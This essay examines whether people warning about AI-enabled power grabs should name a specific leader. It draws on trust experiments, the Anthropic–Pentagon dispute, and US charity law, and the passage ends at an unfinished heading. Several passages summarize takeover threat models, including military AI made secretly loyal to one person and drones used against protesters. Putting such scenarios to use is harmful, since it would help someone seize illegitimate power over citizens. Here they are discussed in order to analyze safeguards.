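When someone must make a judgment, the choice of judges can reduce suspicion of bias. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues took this approach in a 2024 *Nature* paper about Twitter suspensions. According to MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), they sampled 9,000 people who had tweeted about the 2020 election, half using a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, which looks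 like strong evidence of discrimination.

The researchers then looked at what the users had shared before the election. They asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate 60 news sites for trustworthiness. Because readers might suspect the fact-checkers of bias, they also got separate ratings from groups of ordinary people balanced between the parties. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites.

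The researchers also simulated a rule that ignored politics. In one version, users had a 1% chance of suspension each time they shared a link to a site that the balanced groups distrusted. According to Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*, this rule would have suspended 2.41 times as many Trump users as Biden users.

The chance of suspension after *n* such links is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so someone who shares 10 of them has about a 10% chance, and someone who shares 40 has about a 33% chance. The second person runs more than three times the risk under the same rule, even if nobody knows how either of them votes.

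The simulation doesn't rule out bias by Twitter. The actual ratio was 4.4, compared with 2.41 in the simulation, and the difference might reflect bias, Twitter's other rules, or the researchers' choice of 1%. Mosleh and colleagues say only that unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias when behavior also differs. Their coauthor David Rand said the point would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation. The users in the sample were unusually political, so the numbers do not describe conservatives in general.

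Libertarians have also asked, in the magazine Reason, who gets to define misinformation. Using politically balanced groups of raters partly addresses this concern, since half the raters were not the conservatives' opponents. But the researchers still chose the 60 sites to be rated, and people can distrust a site that is right about a particular story.

Politicians show a similar difference. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* reports that 11.3% of the links US Republican politicians posted in 2020–22 went to sites rated untrustworthy in one database, up from 5.9% in 2016–18. The share for Democrats fell from 0.8% to 0.3%.

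The amount of criticism a party attracts is a much worse guide to its conduct. Renault and colleagues found that users of X's Community Notes proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts between January 2023 and June 2024, but raters who normally disagree with one another judged only 13 of them helpful. A reporter who counted accusations would have concluded that Biden constantly posted falsehoods. Across the whole dataset, Republicans wrote 60% of the posts that received a proposed note and 70% of the posts that received a note rated helpful. The gap between the parties grew when both sides had to agree, which is the opposite of what we would expect if partisan note writers had created it.

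An editor who wants to know whether a newspaper's own fact checks are biased would have to sample claims from both parties that reporters hadn't checked, and have people with differing politics check them by the same rule. The number of fact checks about each party can't show whether they are biased.

Nobody can yet check the warning that a particular leader will use AI to stay in power, because it is about the future. A reporter who quotes a serious skeptic of that forecast is reporting a real disagreement. But whether the acts offered as evidence for it have happened, such as an order to drop a limit on surveillance, is a question of fact. The reporter should try to establish the answer rather than just quote two spokespeople who contradict each other.

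## Does naming one side cost the speaker trust?

A reporter who applies one standard to both parties and gets unequal results may lose readers by publishing them. In *Truth-Seeking vs. Balance*, Shin (2026) tested whether this happens. Earlier experiments had mostly looked at how a source treats a single issue. Shin studied how people judge a source by its corrections across many topics, which is closer to how a newspaper or research group earns a reputation.

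Journalists and the public hold different beliefs about who spreads misinformation. Shin's fact-checking datasets show that journalists have corrected Republicans more often than Democrats. In national surveys, however, large parts of the public said that misinformation comes from both parties or mainly from Democrats. A record of correcting Republicans more often can therefore look accurate to a journalist but biased to many readers.

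PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, often gets this reaction. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, reported that PolitiFact had rated 68 statements by Republicans and 23 by Democrats in the first five months of 2025, and it treated the count as proof of partisanship. PolitiFact's audience chief, Ellen Hine, had given another explanation: "we more often fact-check the party that holds power", along with people who repeatedly make misleading or attention-getting statements. Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress that year, so this policy could explain some of the difference. Readers can test this explanation by checking whether the count shifts toward Democrats when they are in power.

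Graham (2026) repeated the complaint in *PolitiFact TILTS Dramatically Against Trump and Republicans In Its 'Fact Checking'*, counting 37 ratings of Democratic officials over eight months, 14 of them "Mostly False" or worse. Neither count is enough to establish whether PolitiFact is biased.

### Which readers penalize one-sided corrections?

In two preregistered experiments, with plans recorded before data collection, Shin compared sources that mostly corrected one party with sources that corrected both about equally. The table shows how credible people found the one-sided sources relative to the balanced ones.

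| Whom the reader blames for misinformation | Source mostly corrects the opposing party | Source mostly corrects the reader's own party |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties | Less credible | Less credible |
| The opposing party | About as credible | Less credible |

People who blame both parties trusted a one-sided source less, even when it mostly corrected the party they opposed. Party loyalty doesn't explain this, since a loyal Democrat should enjoy seeing Republicans corrected. These readers seem to have taken the uneven corrections as a sign of bias.

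That can be a sensible conclusion from a mistaken belief. Suppose a reader thinks both parties make false statements equally often, and then sees that 15 of a source's 20 corrections are of Party A. If that belief were true, a fair checker would correct A at least 15 times only about 2% of the time. If the reader initially saw a 20% chance that the checker was biased and aimed three quarters of its corrections at A, that estimate should rise to about 77% by Bayes' rule. A second reader, who already thinks A makes three quarters of the false statements, expects about 15 corrections of A from a fair checker, so the record gives that reader no new reason to suspect bias.

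People did not find a one-sided source more credible than a balanced one in any of these cases. A research group that names one leader therefore shouldn't expect extra trust from the leader's opponents to offset the trust it loses among others. It also has little reason to fear losing those opponents' trust by being balanced, since people who blamed the other party found balanced corrections just as credible as one-sided ones.

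Shin's participants were judging a pattern of corrections, though, and a single report that names a leader, published alongside many technical papers, is not much of a pattern. An earlier experiment suggests that the rest of a group's work matters. *How Does Topical Diversity Affect Source Credibility* (Shin, 2024) found that Americans considered a fact-checking source more credible when it focused on science than when it focused on politics, with similar effects across partisan groups. Covering entertainment and sports made the source less credible, so people were not just rewarding it for avoiding politics. A group known for studying AI systems may be in a better position to criticize a leader than one that writes about little else.

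### What *Nature* lost by endorsing Biden

The largest measured loss of trust followed an endorsement. In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* criticized Donald Trump's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic and endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an online experiment conducted the following summer with 4,260 Americans. Half read a summary of the endorsement with a screenshot of the original, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang compared the answers of the 3,885 who preferred Biden or Trump.

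| Change after reading about the endorsement, in standard deviations | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Trust that *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| Trust that US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| Trust that US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

A fall of 0.85 standard deviations is very large, enough to move someone from the middle of the sample to about the bottom fifth. Among Biden supporters, only the gain of 0.11 was statistically significant.

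The loss of trust affected what people chose to read. Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants, as the Delta variant was spreading. About 23% of Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s articles, compared with 37% of those who had not. *Nature* therefore lost readers for medical information unrelated to the election.

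People who read about the endorsement did not significantly change their minds about which candidate would have handled the pandemic better or which made better use of science.

Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely that *Nature* had made an endorsement lost two to three times as much trust as those who had been sure it had. If criticism of a leader works the same way, the speakers with the strongest reputation for neutrality, whose warnings would otherwise have the most influence, will lose the most trust. Thomas Mann seemed to accept this loss in 2012 when he spoke of spending "capital".

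Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reran the analysis and confirmed the large loss of trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence that trust in scientists in general had fallen.

Zhang measured trust only once, minutes after people had read the message, so the experiment doesn't show whether the loss lasted. It also tested only an endorsement of a Democrat, so it can't show that Trump supporters are more sensitive than Biden supporters, who might react just as strongly if a journal they respected endorsed a Republican.

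### Endorsing a candidate, criticizing an act and advocating a policy

Scientists who argue for a policy seem to lose much less trust. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed each of 1,235 Americans one of several statements by a fictional climate scientist. Some statements only described research, while others called for action, such as limiting emissions from coal plants. Participants rated the scientist about equally credible in every version except the one that called for building more nuclear plants.

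Zhang reconciles the two results with a scale that the climate scientist Simon Donner proposed in 2014. The more a statement depends on the speaker's values and worldview, the more Donner expected it to alienate people with other views. Supporting a policy is moderately risky on this scale, and telling people how to vote to get that policy is near the riskiest end.

Many Germans also apparently want politicians to use scientific advice but don't want scientists to act like politicians. In surveys described in *An anchor in troubled times*, the share who wanted political decisions based on science rose from 56% in September 2019 to 81% in April 2020, although the first survey asked about climate protests and the second about COVID-19. Agreement that it is "not up to scientists to get involved in politics" increased over the pandemic too.

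Criticizing a leader's act is neither an endorsement nor a policy proposal. Three invented sentences show the difference:

- "The government should need a warrant before it uses AI to search citizens' messages" advocates a policy, and it would bind any president.
- "In March the president dropped the warrant requirement" criticizes an act, and readers can check whether it happened.
- "Vote for the president's opponent" endorses a candidate.

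A fourth sentence, "This president is the main threat to democracy", is harder to classify. It doesn't tell anyone how to vote, but listeners will easily guess whom the speaker wants to lose. It also depends on a judgment about how much each of the president's acts matters. The president's supporters may therefore react to it much as they would to an endorsement of an opponent, even though it is nonpartisan in the legal sense.

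Zhang left open whether *Nature* would have lost as much trust if it had criticized Trump in the same words without endorsing Biden. That is the question a nonpartisan group most needs answered. The closest evidence comes from fact checks, which criticize a named politician for a particular statement.

Fact checks change what people believe. In *Fact-checking Trump's election lies can improve confidence in U.S. elections*, Bailard, Porter and Gross (2022) found that fact checks of Trump's false claims raised confidence in the 2020 election, mainly among Democrats and independents, but found no evidence of an effect on voting. Coppock et al. (2023), summarizing earlier research, report that supporters of both parties hold more accurate beliefs after reading fact checks but barely change their opinion of the politician. Similarly, a warning about a leader might persuade people that an event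 took place but not that the leader is dangerous.

People who make corrections can still lose trust. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports two experiments in Chile with 1,472 participants. Political fact checks made people's beliefs more accurate, but those who read them trusted the news less and thought the media more biased than those who didn't. The difference was larger when the fact check contradicted a claim that suited the reader's politics. Two smaller American experiments in *The influence of fact checking is disputed* found a similar pattern, with people rating corrections of the opposing party's politicians as more credible.

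Some of the lost trust may have little to do with parties. PsyPost's *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* describes research suggesting that people are warier of journalists who call a claim false than of those who confirm one. Calling a claim false is a kind of accusation, and it may invite suspicion whoever the target is. But *How news coverage of misinformation shapes perceptions and trust* found that news stories about misinformation increased trust in print news while reducing trust in news on social media. Most of those stories blamed social media, which may have led readers to think better of print.

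Speakers probably lose less trust by criticizing an act than by making an endorsement, but they still lose some, mostly among people who support the person criticized.

### Do warnings from the leader's own party persuade more?

A Republican who criticizes a Republican president has an obvious reason to stay quiet, so listeners can't easily attribute the criticism to party loyalty. In a 2009 study, Matthew Baum and Tim Groeling tested this idea with an experiment and a national survey about the Iraq War. They found that statements that hurt the speaker's own party moved public opinion more than statements that helped the party.

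Corrections of false beliefs show a similar effect. In August 2009 Sarah Palin, the previous year's Republican candidate for vice president, wrote that under President Barack Obama's health plan a "death panel" would decide who deserved care. In a Pew survey that month, 47% of Republicans who had heard the claim or something like it said they believed it. Adam Berinsky later tested corrections from different sources, and the one from a Republican politician worked best, among Democrats as well as Republicans. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs reported in 2018 that corrections of misinformation about climate change were also most persuasive when they came from Republicans.

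Evidence about warnings to protect democracy is more mixed. Katherine Clayton and Robb Willer found that after Republican politicians vouched for American elections, Republican voters became more confident in them. But Alexander Wuttke, Florian Sichart and Florian Foos tested speeches that Republicans gave in defense of democracy after the attack on the Capitol, and detected no effect.

One possible reason for the difference is that people can accept a correction by giving up one belief, but to accept a speech about democracy they may have to reconsider a leader they voted for. They may also stop seeing a critic as a member of their party. Liz Cheney, whom House Republicans had already removed from their leadership, lost her primary in August 2022 by about 37 points. Voters who had come to see her as an ally of the Democrats had no special reason to listen to her. Dean Ball had worked for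 the administration, which gave his essay on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an advantage, but nobody has measured whether it persuaded Republicans.

A conservative reputation earns an organization less trust than party membership earns a politician. In research described by MIT Sloan, Cameron Martel and David Rand found that Republican-leaning Americans trusted fact-checkers less, whether the organization leaned right or left. A research group can't expect Republicans to trust it just because it has hired some conservatives.

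People can still learn from a source they distrust or consider biased, however. Martel and Rand also combined 21 experiments in which fact-checkers' labels marked headlines as false. The labels reduced belief in those headlines by about 28% on average, and by about 13% among the people who trusted fact-checkers least. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) found, in a smaller experiment with 216 participants, that warnings worked even when they came from fact-checkers with a known political stance.

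### Which audience has to be moved?

The research group with two drafts has to weigh lost trust against the extra information that a name provides. It can do this roughly by multiplying the size of each group of readers by how much they trust the warning, and then by how much they would learn if they believed it. The numbers below are invented, and trust and information both run from 0 to 1.

| Readers | Number | Unnamed: trust × information | Result | Named: trust × information | Result |
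|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's opponents | 40 | 0.6 × 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.6 × 0.2 | 4.8 |
| People who blame both parties | 20 | 0.6 × 0.3 | 3.6 | 0.5 × 0.6 | 6.0 |
| The leader's supporters | 40 | 0.5 × 0.3 | 6.0 | 0.2 × 0.6 | 4.8 |
| Everyone | 100 | | 12.0 | | 15.6 |

The trust figures follow the pattern in Shin's experiments. Opponents learn the least because they already suspect the leader.

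The warning that names the leader does better overall but worse among the leader's supporters. The group should use it if the goal is to teach voters in general what to look for. To win a law that limits every president's use of AI, the group may need the version that doesn't name the leader. Such a law requires either the president's signature or two thirds of both houses of Congress, so it will probably need votes from the leader's own party.

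In this example, including a name doubles what each group would learn, so it helps with any group whose trust falls by less than half. Supporters' trust falls by 60%, from 0.5 to 0.2, so the name does not help with them. If a respected member of the leader's party gave the same named warning and supporters' trust fell only to 0.3, their result would be 7.2, and the name would help with every group. In Zhang's experiment, Trump supporters' requests for *Nature*'s articles fell by 38%. If a named warning reduced its audience by the same share, those who kept listening would have to learn about 1.6 times as much to make up for those who stopped.

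The information figures may overstate the advantage of the draft that names a side. A clearer account may teach people very little about a familiar subject, and *Trump Lies, Truth Dies* found that falsely balanced reports had largely no effect on beliefs about voter fraud. Naming a side might add more to a warning about AI, which most voters have thought about less.

The table also leaves out the group's later work. Suppose the group publishes one more report, on technical safeguards, which would teach 0.3 each to people who blame both parties and to the leader's supporters if they trusted it fully. If their trust is still at the lower level, the report loses 0.6 among people who blame both parties and 3.6 among supporters. The total loss of 4.2 is more than the 3.6 the group gained by naming the leader. If trust recovers before the next report, the group loses nothing further. The choice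 could therefore depend mainly on how long the loss of trust lasts, which Zhang's experiment did not measure.

### What no experiment has tested

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have tested a warning that a named leader will misuse AI. Readers can't check a forecast against the record as they can a fact check, so they may rely more on what they think of the speaker.

Naming a leader could also change people's views on the issue itself. Zhang tested something similar by reminding participants of *Nature*'s endorsement and then asking about climate change. The reminder did not significantly reduce Trump supporters' belief that humans are causing it. But Americans have argued about climate change along party lines for decades, and most had probably made up their minds. Many have no settled opinion about who should control a military's AI. If they first hear of the problem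 as a charge against their own party's president, they may oppose safeguards they would otherwise have supported.

Nearly all these experiments surveyed ordinary adults, while much of the work on AI and power is for officials, legislators and engineers. An official may privately agree with a warning that names one side but be unable to cite it in a memo to the president's staff. An engineer at an AI company may care less about the author's politics than about whether anyone has asked for a system that obeys one person.

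## How have researchers on AI and concentrated power handled the choice?

Researchers on AI and power write largely for officials and engineers. Forethought reports that it advises staff at leading AI companies, and its coup paper makes separate recommendations for AI developers and for governments. Until January 2029, Trump's administration would have to carry out most of the recommendations for the American government. Forethought's researchers have generally described the danger without naming Trump, although some of their descriptions come much closer to describing him than others.

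### Stories with invented villains

In Rose Hadshar's 80,000 Hours article about the fictional company Apex AI, a council of officials and executives controls all American AI development, and Apex holds three of its nine seats. The president appears only once, to propose blocking Apex's merger with a rival. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would wreck the economy and let China overtake the United States, and the proposal "dies quietly". In a vignette that Davidson and his coauthors published to go with their paper, the villain, Dr. Nathan Reeves, runs a government AI project, makes the military's AI secretly loyal to himself, and has combat robots surround the White House.

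Readers of either party can follow these stories without having to defend a politician, and neither story will go out of date when Trump leaves office. But even when every name is invented, the writer still decides who will be dangerous. In both stories, the plotters have to get past the president. A reader who remembered only the stories would worry about the people who run AI projects, and might want the president to have more control over them.

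The same writers discuss dangerous presidents elsewhere. Hadshar's article includes military AI loyal to a head of state among the routes to a coup, and Forethought lists heads of state among the most likely plotters, along with military officials and the leaders of AI projects. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar set her opening scenario in "a country like the United States", but the people in control were a small group of oligarchs who let elections continue. Her second example of a power grab was a head of state who cancels an election.

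Davidson came closer to current politics on AXRP in August 2025. He described an American president who, during tension with China, insists that military AI obey the commander in chief. People object, but this president has already "set a precedent of really nailing people who push back" and gets the policy through. Later the president can send drones to clear protesters, and can fire or jail any official who refuses to cooperate.

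Davidson never said whom he had in mind, if anyone. Many listeners would have thought of Trump, but the detail about punishing critics might be a comment on him or just a step any such plot would need. This ambiguity means that a Republican official could recommend the interview to a colleague, but also that nobody can tell from it how dangerous Davidson thinks Trump is.

### Acts without a name

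Forethought's 2026 policy post is more specific about the present government. It mentions reports that the military used Claude in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro and to help choose targets in Iran. It also notes that the June executive order could give agencies early access to new models. It does not name Trump. The post calls for a nonpartisan coalition that would include civil liberties groups, constitutional lawyers and national security think tanks as well as people who work on AI safety.

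The post also praises the administration for an executive order that requires the government's AI systems to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The author calls these "great requirements" and wants Congress to put them into law. The praise fits the post's argument, since a president would find it harder to use an AI system for propaganda if the law required the system to be truthful. A cynic could still see the praise as flattery to keep officials listening.

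Readers can check each of these acts, unlike a story about Apex AI. But the post gives no opinion on whether this administration is more likely than another to abuse its powers, and the acts don't settle that. Presidents of both parties have ordered raids and air strikes. Using AI in them shows that the government already relies on AI for some of its most dangerous work, not that the president wants to stay in office unlawfully. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is more relevant, because a judge later found that the government had retaliated against a critic. The post mentions that dispute only as something that made Congress pay attention.

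That remark helps answer one of the main complaints about neutral wording, that vague warnings move nobody to act. By Forethought's own account, a public fight between a named company and a named department got AI weapons and surveillance onto Congress's agenda. Hadshar's article reported that as of September 2025 only a few dozen people were working on AI-enabled power concentration, and that the only public round of grants she knew of was worth $4 million. The subject was still new then, so those small numbers don't prove that the general warnings had failed. But legislators seem to have responded more to a real conflict than to descriptions of a possible one.

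### Why leave the name out?

80,000 Hours gives reasons for caution in warning about power concentration, and they have little to do with party politics. Warnings could provoke opposition from people who stand to gain from concentrated power, give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or start a race among groups to seize it first. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs".

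Leaving out names helps with only some of these problems. A president who recognizes himself in a warning will probably resist it more, and a scramble is more likely if each party hears that the other is about to take over. But a detailed account of how to stage a coup gives people the same ideas whether or not it names anyone, and pointing out what a president has already done gives that president no new ideas. 80,000 Hours has better advice for avoiding giving people ideas, which is to work on safeguards such as transparency rules and audits rather than detailed descriptions of possible attacks.

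Gentler words can also be less precise. "Power concentration" covers both a company that grows enormously rich and a president who cancels an election. The article uses "power grab" for someone seizing control of an institution, and it would be harder to understand without that term.

A more familiar reason for leaving names out is to keep access to the government. The president appoints the officials who buy the military's AI and write the rules for using it, and they are unlikely to take advice from someone who has called the president a future dictator. After the 2024 election, some people concerned about AI argued that open partisanship would have made their organizations less useful once Trump won.

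This is a good reason for a group that wants a particular rule changed, but a weaker one if the group needs the cooperation of the person most likely to break the rule. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power. It answers that a leader can't remove some of them alone, that well-argued ones are harder to remove, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never think of trying.

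It lists a company's terms of service, if technical controls enforce them, among the safeguards that a leader can't remove alone. The Pentagon dispute makes that example look weaker. The administration could not make Anthropic drop its two limits on the use of Claude, but it could punish the company and buy from another one. OpenAI announced its own deal soon after the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic passed, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Critics said the deal lacked proper protections against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented stronger language a few days later.

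Forethought argues that even powerful leaders should want protection from coups, since nobody knows who will be able to stage one. This argument is weak when made to a sitting president, who already commands the military. It should work better on members of Congress, candidates for 2028, and a president who worries about their successor.

Those readers also decide whether a safeguard lasts. If Democrats passed a limit on military AI and called it protection against Trump, they might lose interest in it under a Democratic president, and Republicans would remember it as an attack on their party. Forethought proposes a rule that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Because the rule doesn't single out a party, neither party would have a reason to drop it in 2029.

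Another worry is that politicians will believe the warnings and draw the wrong lesson. A president who fears an AI-enabled coup may decide it is safest to put loyal allies in charge of the AI companies or the agencies that supervise them. This would seem even more reasonable if the warning were about a coup by the other party. Democrats and Republicans could each keep the other away from advanced AI in the name of preventing a coup.

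Officials can use even a neutrally worded warning about company heads to justify taking control of companies. When the Pentagon formally labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a senior official told Axios that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Hadshar acknowledges that closer oversight of AI companies could make it easier for government officials to seize power. The content of a safeguard therefore matters more than the wording of the warning. Forethought wants the military to buy AI from several suppliers and government AI not to serve partisan interests. Both rules would limit a president's allies as much as anyone else.

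### Writers who name Trump

A writer can be very alarmed about American democracy without blaming one party. *Destabilization of the United States* (2022) argues that instability there could be the biggest setback for efforts to manage AI, pandemics and war between great powers. It puts the country in a category with a 4% annual risk of civil conflict, or about 34% over ten years if the rate stays constant. Its summary says nearly every path to instability is partly due to polarization, an explanation that readers of either party could accept.

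Others blamed Trump and the Republican Party directly, especially after he returned to office in 2025. Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, were among those who debated whether to name Trump. Many people who work on AI risk belong to this movement. Opponents said that mainstream news outlets amplify the left's fears and ignore the right's, and that taking sides would alienate tens of millions of voters. They thought the movement would do more good by explaining AI and other catastrophic risks to officials of both parties. The other side replied that threats to democracy are not always spread evenly between parties, and that nobody should start by assuming they are.

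Both sides could be right. Even if the threat comes mainly from one political actor, a small movement with expertise in AI may have little to add to a subject that already gets heavy news coverage.

The bluntest case for taking sides is *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates*, published in December 2025 by the blogger Ozy Brennan. Brennan wrote that President Trump had "tried to do a coup" after losing the 2020 election, and listed his more recent acts, including retaliatory prosecutions, refusing to spend money that Congress had allocated, and deploying California's National Guard without the governor's consent. Brennan also noted things Trump had not done, such as mass arrests of political enemies, and cited a Metaculus forecast of a 10% chance that the United States would stop being a democracy by 2030.

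Brennan recommended particular candidates, which goes well beyond naming a threat and is partisan by any definition. Brennan's worry about AI is that the Trump administration might write the rules for a very dangerous technology while ignoring experts and listening to the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismisses the risks. The post warns about both Trump and AI, but it does not claim that Trump would use AI to stay in power. Readers have to make that connection themselves. Forethought's researchers describe it in detail, but without naming anyone.

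Brennan also wanted some readers to keep their access to the Trump administration. American political donations are public, so Brennan told readers who could work in the administration not to donate. Brennan also said they should probably take the job, reasoning that aides and civil servants had restrained Trump in his first term and might do so again. Brennan could say this openly because the advice was for some people to campaign against the president while others stayed acceptable to his staff.

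In the comments, a Trump supporter answered the list point by point. The commenter thought presidential control of prosecutors and civil servants makes government more democratic, because voters elect the president but not the staff. On retaliatory prosecutions, the commenter admitted there had been damage but said Democrats had started it by prosecuting Trump. The commenter did not believe at all Brennan's claim that Trump had defied as many as one in three court orders.

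The commenter was right to be suspicious of that figure. A Washington Post analysis in July 2025 had found accusations of defiance, which are not proof, in about a third of the cases it examined. But the commenter did not dispute the most serious charge, and referred to Trump's "attempted coup" while arguing that his second term might do more good than the attempt had done harm. A warning about heads of state in general would probably not have drawn such a useful reply. Because Brennan had named Trump and listed his acts, the commenter could point out a weak claim, accept a strong one, and explain that the two disagreed about whether independent officials protect democracy or escape democratic control.

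Some people who share Brennan's alarm think opposition to Trump will fail unless it includes Republicans, perhaps former members of his own staff. They would therefore focus on violations of the Constitution and leave ordinary policy disputes aside. Brennan partly follows this approach by recommending moderates who could win seats from Republicans, but also lists Trump's cuts to foreign aid among the main reasons to oppose him. A conservative who wants both less foreign aid and a president who obeys the courts would have trouble accepting the whole case.

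### What Dario Amodei said in public and in private

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used both approaches. On January 26, 2026, he published an essay on the dangers of AI, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. In it he called AI-powered mass surveillance and propaganda illegitimate when a government directs them at its own people, according to The Decoder. To protect civil liberties, he suggested new laws or even a constitutional amendment, with limits that would apply to any government.

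That same day, Amodei connected the essay to the killing of Alex Pretti by federal agents during an immigration crackdown in Minneapolis. Without naming the president, he wrote on X that "the horror we're seeing in Minnesota" made the essay's emphasis on democratic rights at home particularly relevant. Bloomberg Law's *Amodei, Hoffman Join Tech Workers Decrying Minnesota Violence* (2026) described him as joining a growing number of technology leaders who had spoken out.

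He was much blunter a month later in a memo to his staff. On February 27, within hours of Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's models, he wrote that the administration disliked the company because "we haven't donated to Trump". He added that Anthropic had not given Trump "dictator-style praise", while Altman had. The Information obtained the memo, and Futurism and The Decoder quoted it at greater length.

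The memo leaked on March 4. The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei apologized for the memo's tone, said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", and called it out of date. He also said Anthropic had not leaked it. He did not say which of its claims were wrong, and Anthropic still planned to challenge the supply chain designation in court.

Some of those claims are easy to check. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had reportedly given $25 million to a political committee supporting Trump, and Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Amodei's explanation for the administration's hostility is harder to establish. Judge Rita Lin's ruling in August supports the general idea that the government was punishing Anthropic, but she found that it was doing so because of the company's criticism, not because the company had failed to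 donate. "Dictator-style praise" is an insult, and donation records can't show that it was fair.

The memo seems to have done damage, though probably less than it first appears. The Information reported signs before the leak that Anthropic was seeking a compromise, and Axios wrote that the memo had jeopardized the negotiations. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced the designation before Amodei wrote the memo, so it can't have caused that decision. The memo also attacked a competitor and speculated about motives, so it is a poor test of what would happen to someone who calmly named a leader and listed his acts.

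The apology made it harder to know what Amodei believed. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* treated it as written under pressure. He may have meant the apology, since people do regret things they write in anger. But the government was threatening his company's business at the time, so he would have had reason to apologize even if he didn't mean it.

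Altman also avoided names in public. He said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, and Fortune (2026) took this as a veiled reply to Amodei.

By June, Amodei had returned to general language. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warned that governments could use automated armies to entrench their power and that companies could become powerful enough to capture the state. He proposed banning domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and giving courts or a legal review panel an "off switch" for them. He also wanted anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, to have AI at least as capable as the government's. He thanked the Trump administration for its executive order and hoped for a "broad nonpartisan coalition".

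In the essay, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous AI models, but only with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". That condition seems to reflect his company's dispute with the Pentagon. It would also protect a company that had offended a Democratic president.

Amodei does name foreign governments. In February he told CBS News that the United States had to defend itself against "autocratic adversaries like China and like Russia" (Fortune, 2026), and the June essay proposes tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. He evidently has no general rule against naming a threat, though the rulers of China and Russia do face far fewer checks than an American president. An American executive also risks much less in Washington by criticizing Beijing than by criticizing the president.

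### Do readers know what the authors think?

Careful public wording can mislead people about how worried a field is. Suppose ten of 20 researchers think the sitting president is unusually likely to misuse AI, but only two of them name him. The other 18 researchers all write about "heads of state", so readers can't tell that eight of them are especially worried about him too.

Someone who counts the named warnings will conclude that 10% of these researchers are especially worried about this president, when the true figure is 50%. A more experienced reader, who knows how often researchers leave the name out, will learn almost nothing from the phrase "head of state". Eight of the 18 researchers who use it, or 44%, are especially worried about this president, which is close to the 50% the reader would have guessed beforehand. Officials and other researchers may well read the phrase this way,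 but voters are more likely to take it at face value.

Writers who do have someone in mind can't truthfully use the disclaimer in Hadshar's article, but they can say so without accusing that person on every page. At least one person who writes about these questions has told readers that concern about Trump's presidency motivates the work, while arguing only from principles that would apply to many presidents. That work discusses what the courts can do when a president defies them, and whom the military should obey if the president and the courts give conflicting orders.

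That kind of disclosure takes only a sentence and lets readers watch for bias in the argument that follows. It also gives up some of the advantages of neutral wording. An official who wants to pass the paper around the White House has to explain that sentence, and some of Trump's supporters will stop reading when they reach it. Those who continue can still judge whether the proposed rule would be good under a Democratic president.

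## What holds institutions back from naming a leader?

A researcher who admits to worrying about one president may lose some readers. The researcher's institution also has to consider its tax status, funding and legal bills. Its caution comes partly from what the law forbids and partly from what a hostile government might do to it even if it has broken no law.

### What US charity law forbids

Most American charities and research nonprofits have 501(c)(3) status, named after a section of the tax code. They pay no federal income tax, and their donors can deduct gifts. In return, they may not take part in any campaign for or against a candidate for public office. Senator Lyndon Johnson added this ban, often called the Johnson Amendment, to a tax bill in 1954, and the Senate accepted it without debate. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can revoke the status of a charity that breaks the ban.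 It can also tax the money spent on the violation at 10%, and at a further 100% if the charity doesn't correct the violation.

The ban covers elections, so charities may still criticize what officials do and take sides on policies that divide the candidates. But it can be hard to tell when criticism of an official becomes opposition to a candidate. In *Rev. Rul. 2007–41* (2007), the IRS says it considers all the circumstances. A statement is riskier if it identifies a candidate, comes close to an election, mentions voting, or takes up an issue on which the candidates differ. It is safer if the charity has made the same point for years or is responding to something outside the campaign, such as a vote in Congress.

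Two of the IRS's invented cases show how much timing matters. In one, a university buys newspaper advertisements shortly before a primary, telling readers that a senator who is running has opposed measures to help students attend college and asking them to call him about a pending bill. The IRS allows this because the Senate is about to vote on the bill and education has not been an issue between the senator and any opponent. In the other, shortly before an election, a group runs a radio advertisement that ends, "Tell Governor E what you think about our under-funded schools." The IRS treats this as campaigning, even though the advertisement does not mention the governor's record, because no vote is due, the group has not run a series of similar advertisements, and the governor's opponent is attacking him over school funding.

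A charity's leaders can still endorse candidates as private citizens. A hospital's chief executive may appear in a candidate's advertisement, as long as the hospital doesn't pay for it. A university president may not endorse a candidate in the alumni newsletter, even if the president personally pays for that part of the issue.

### Three sentences about a president's use of AI

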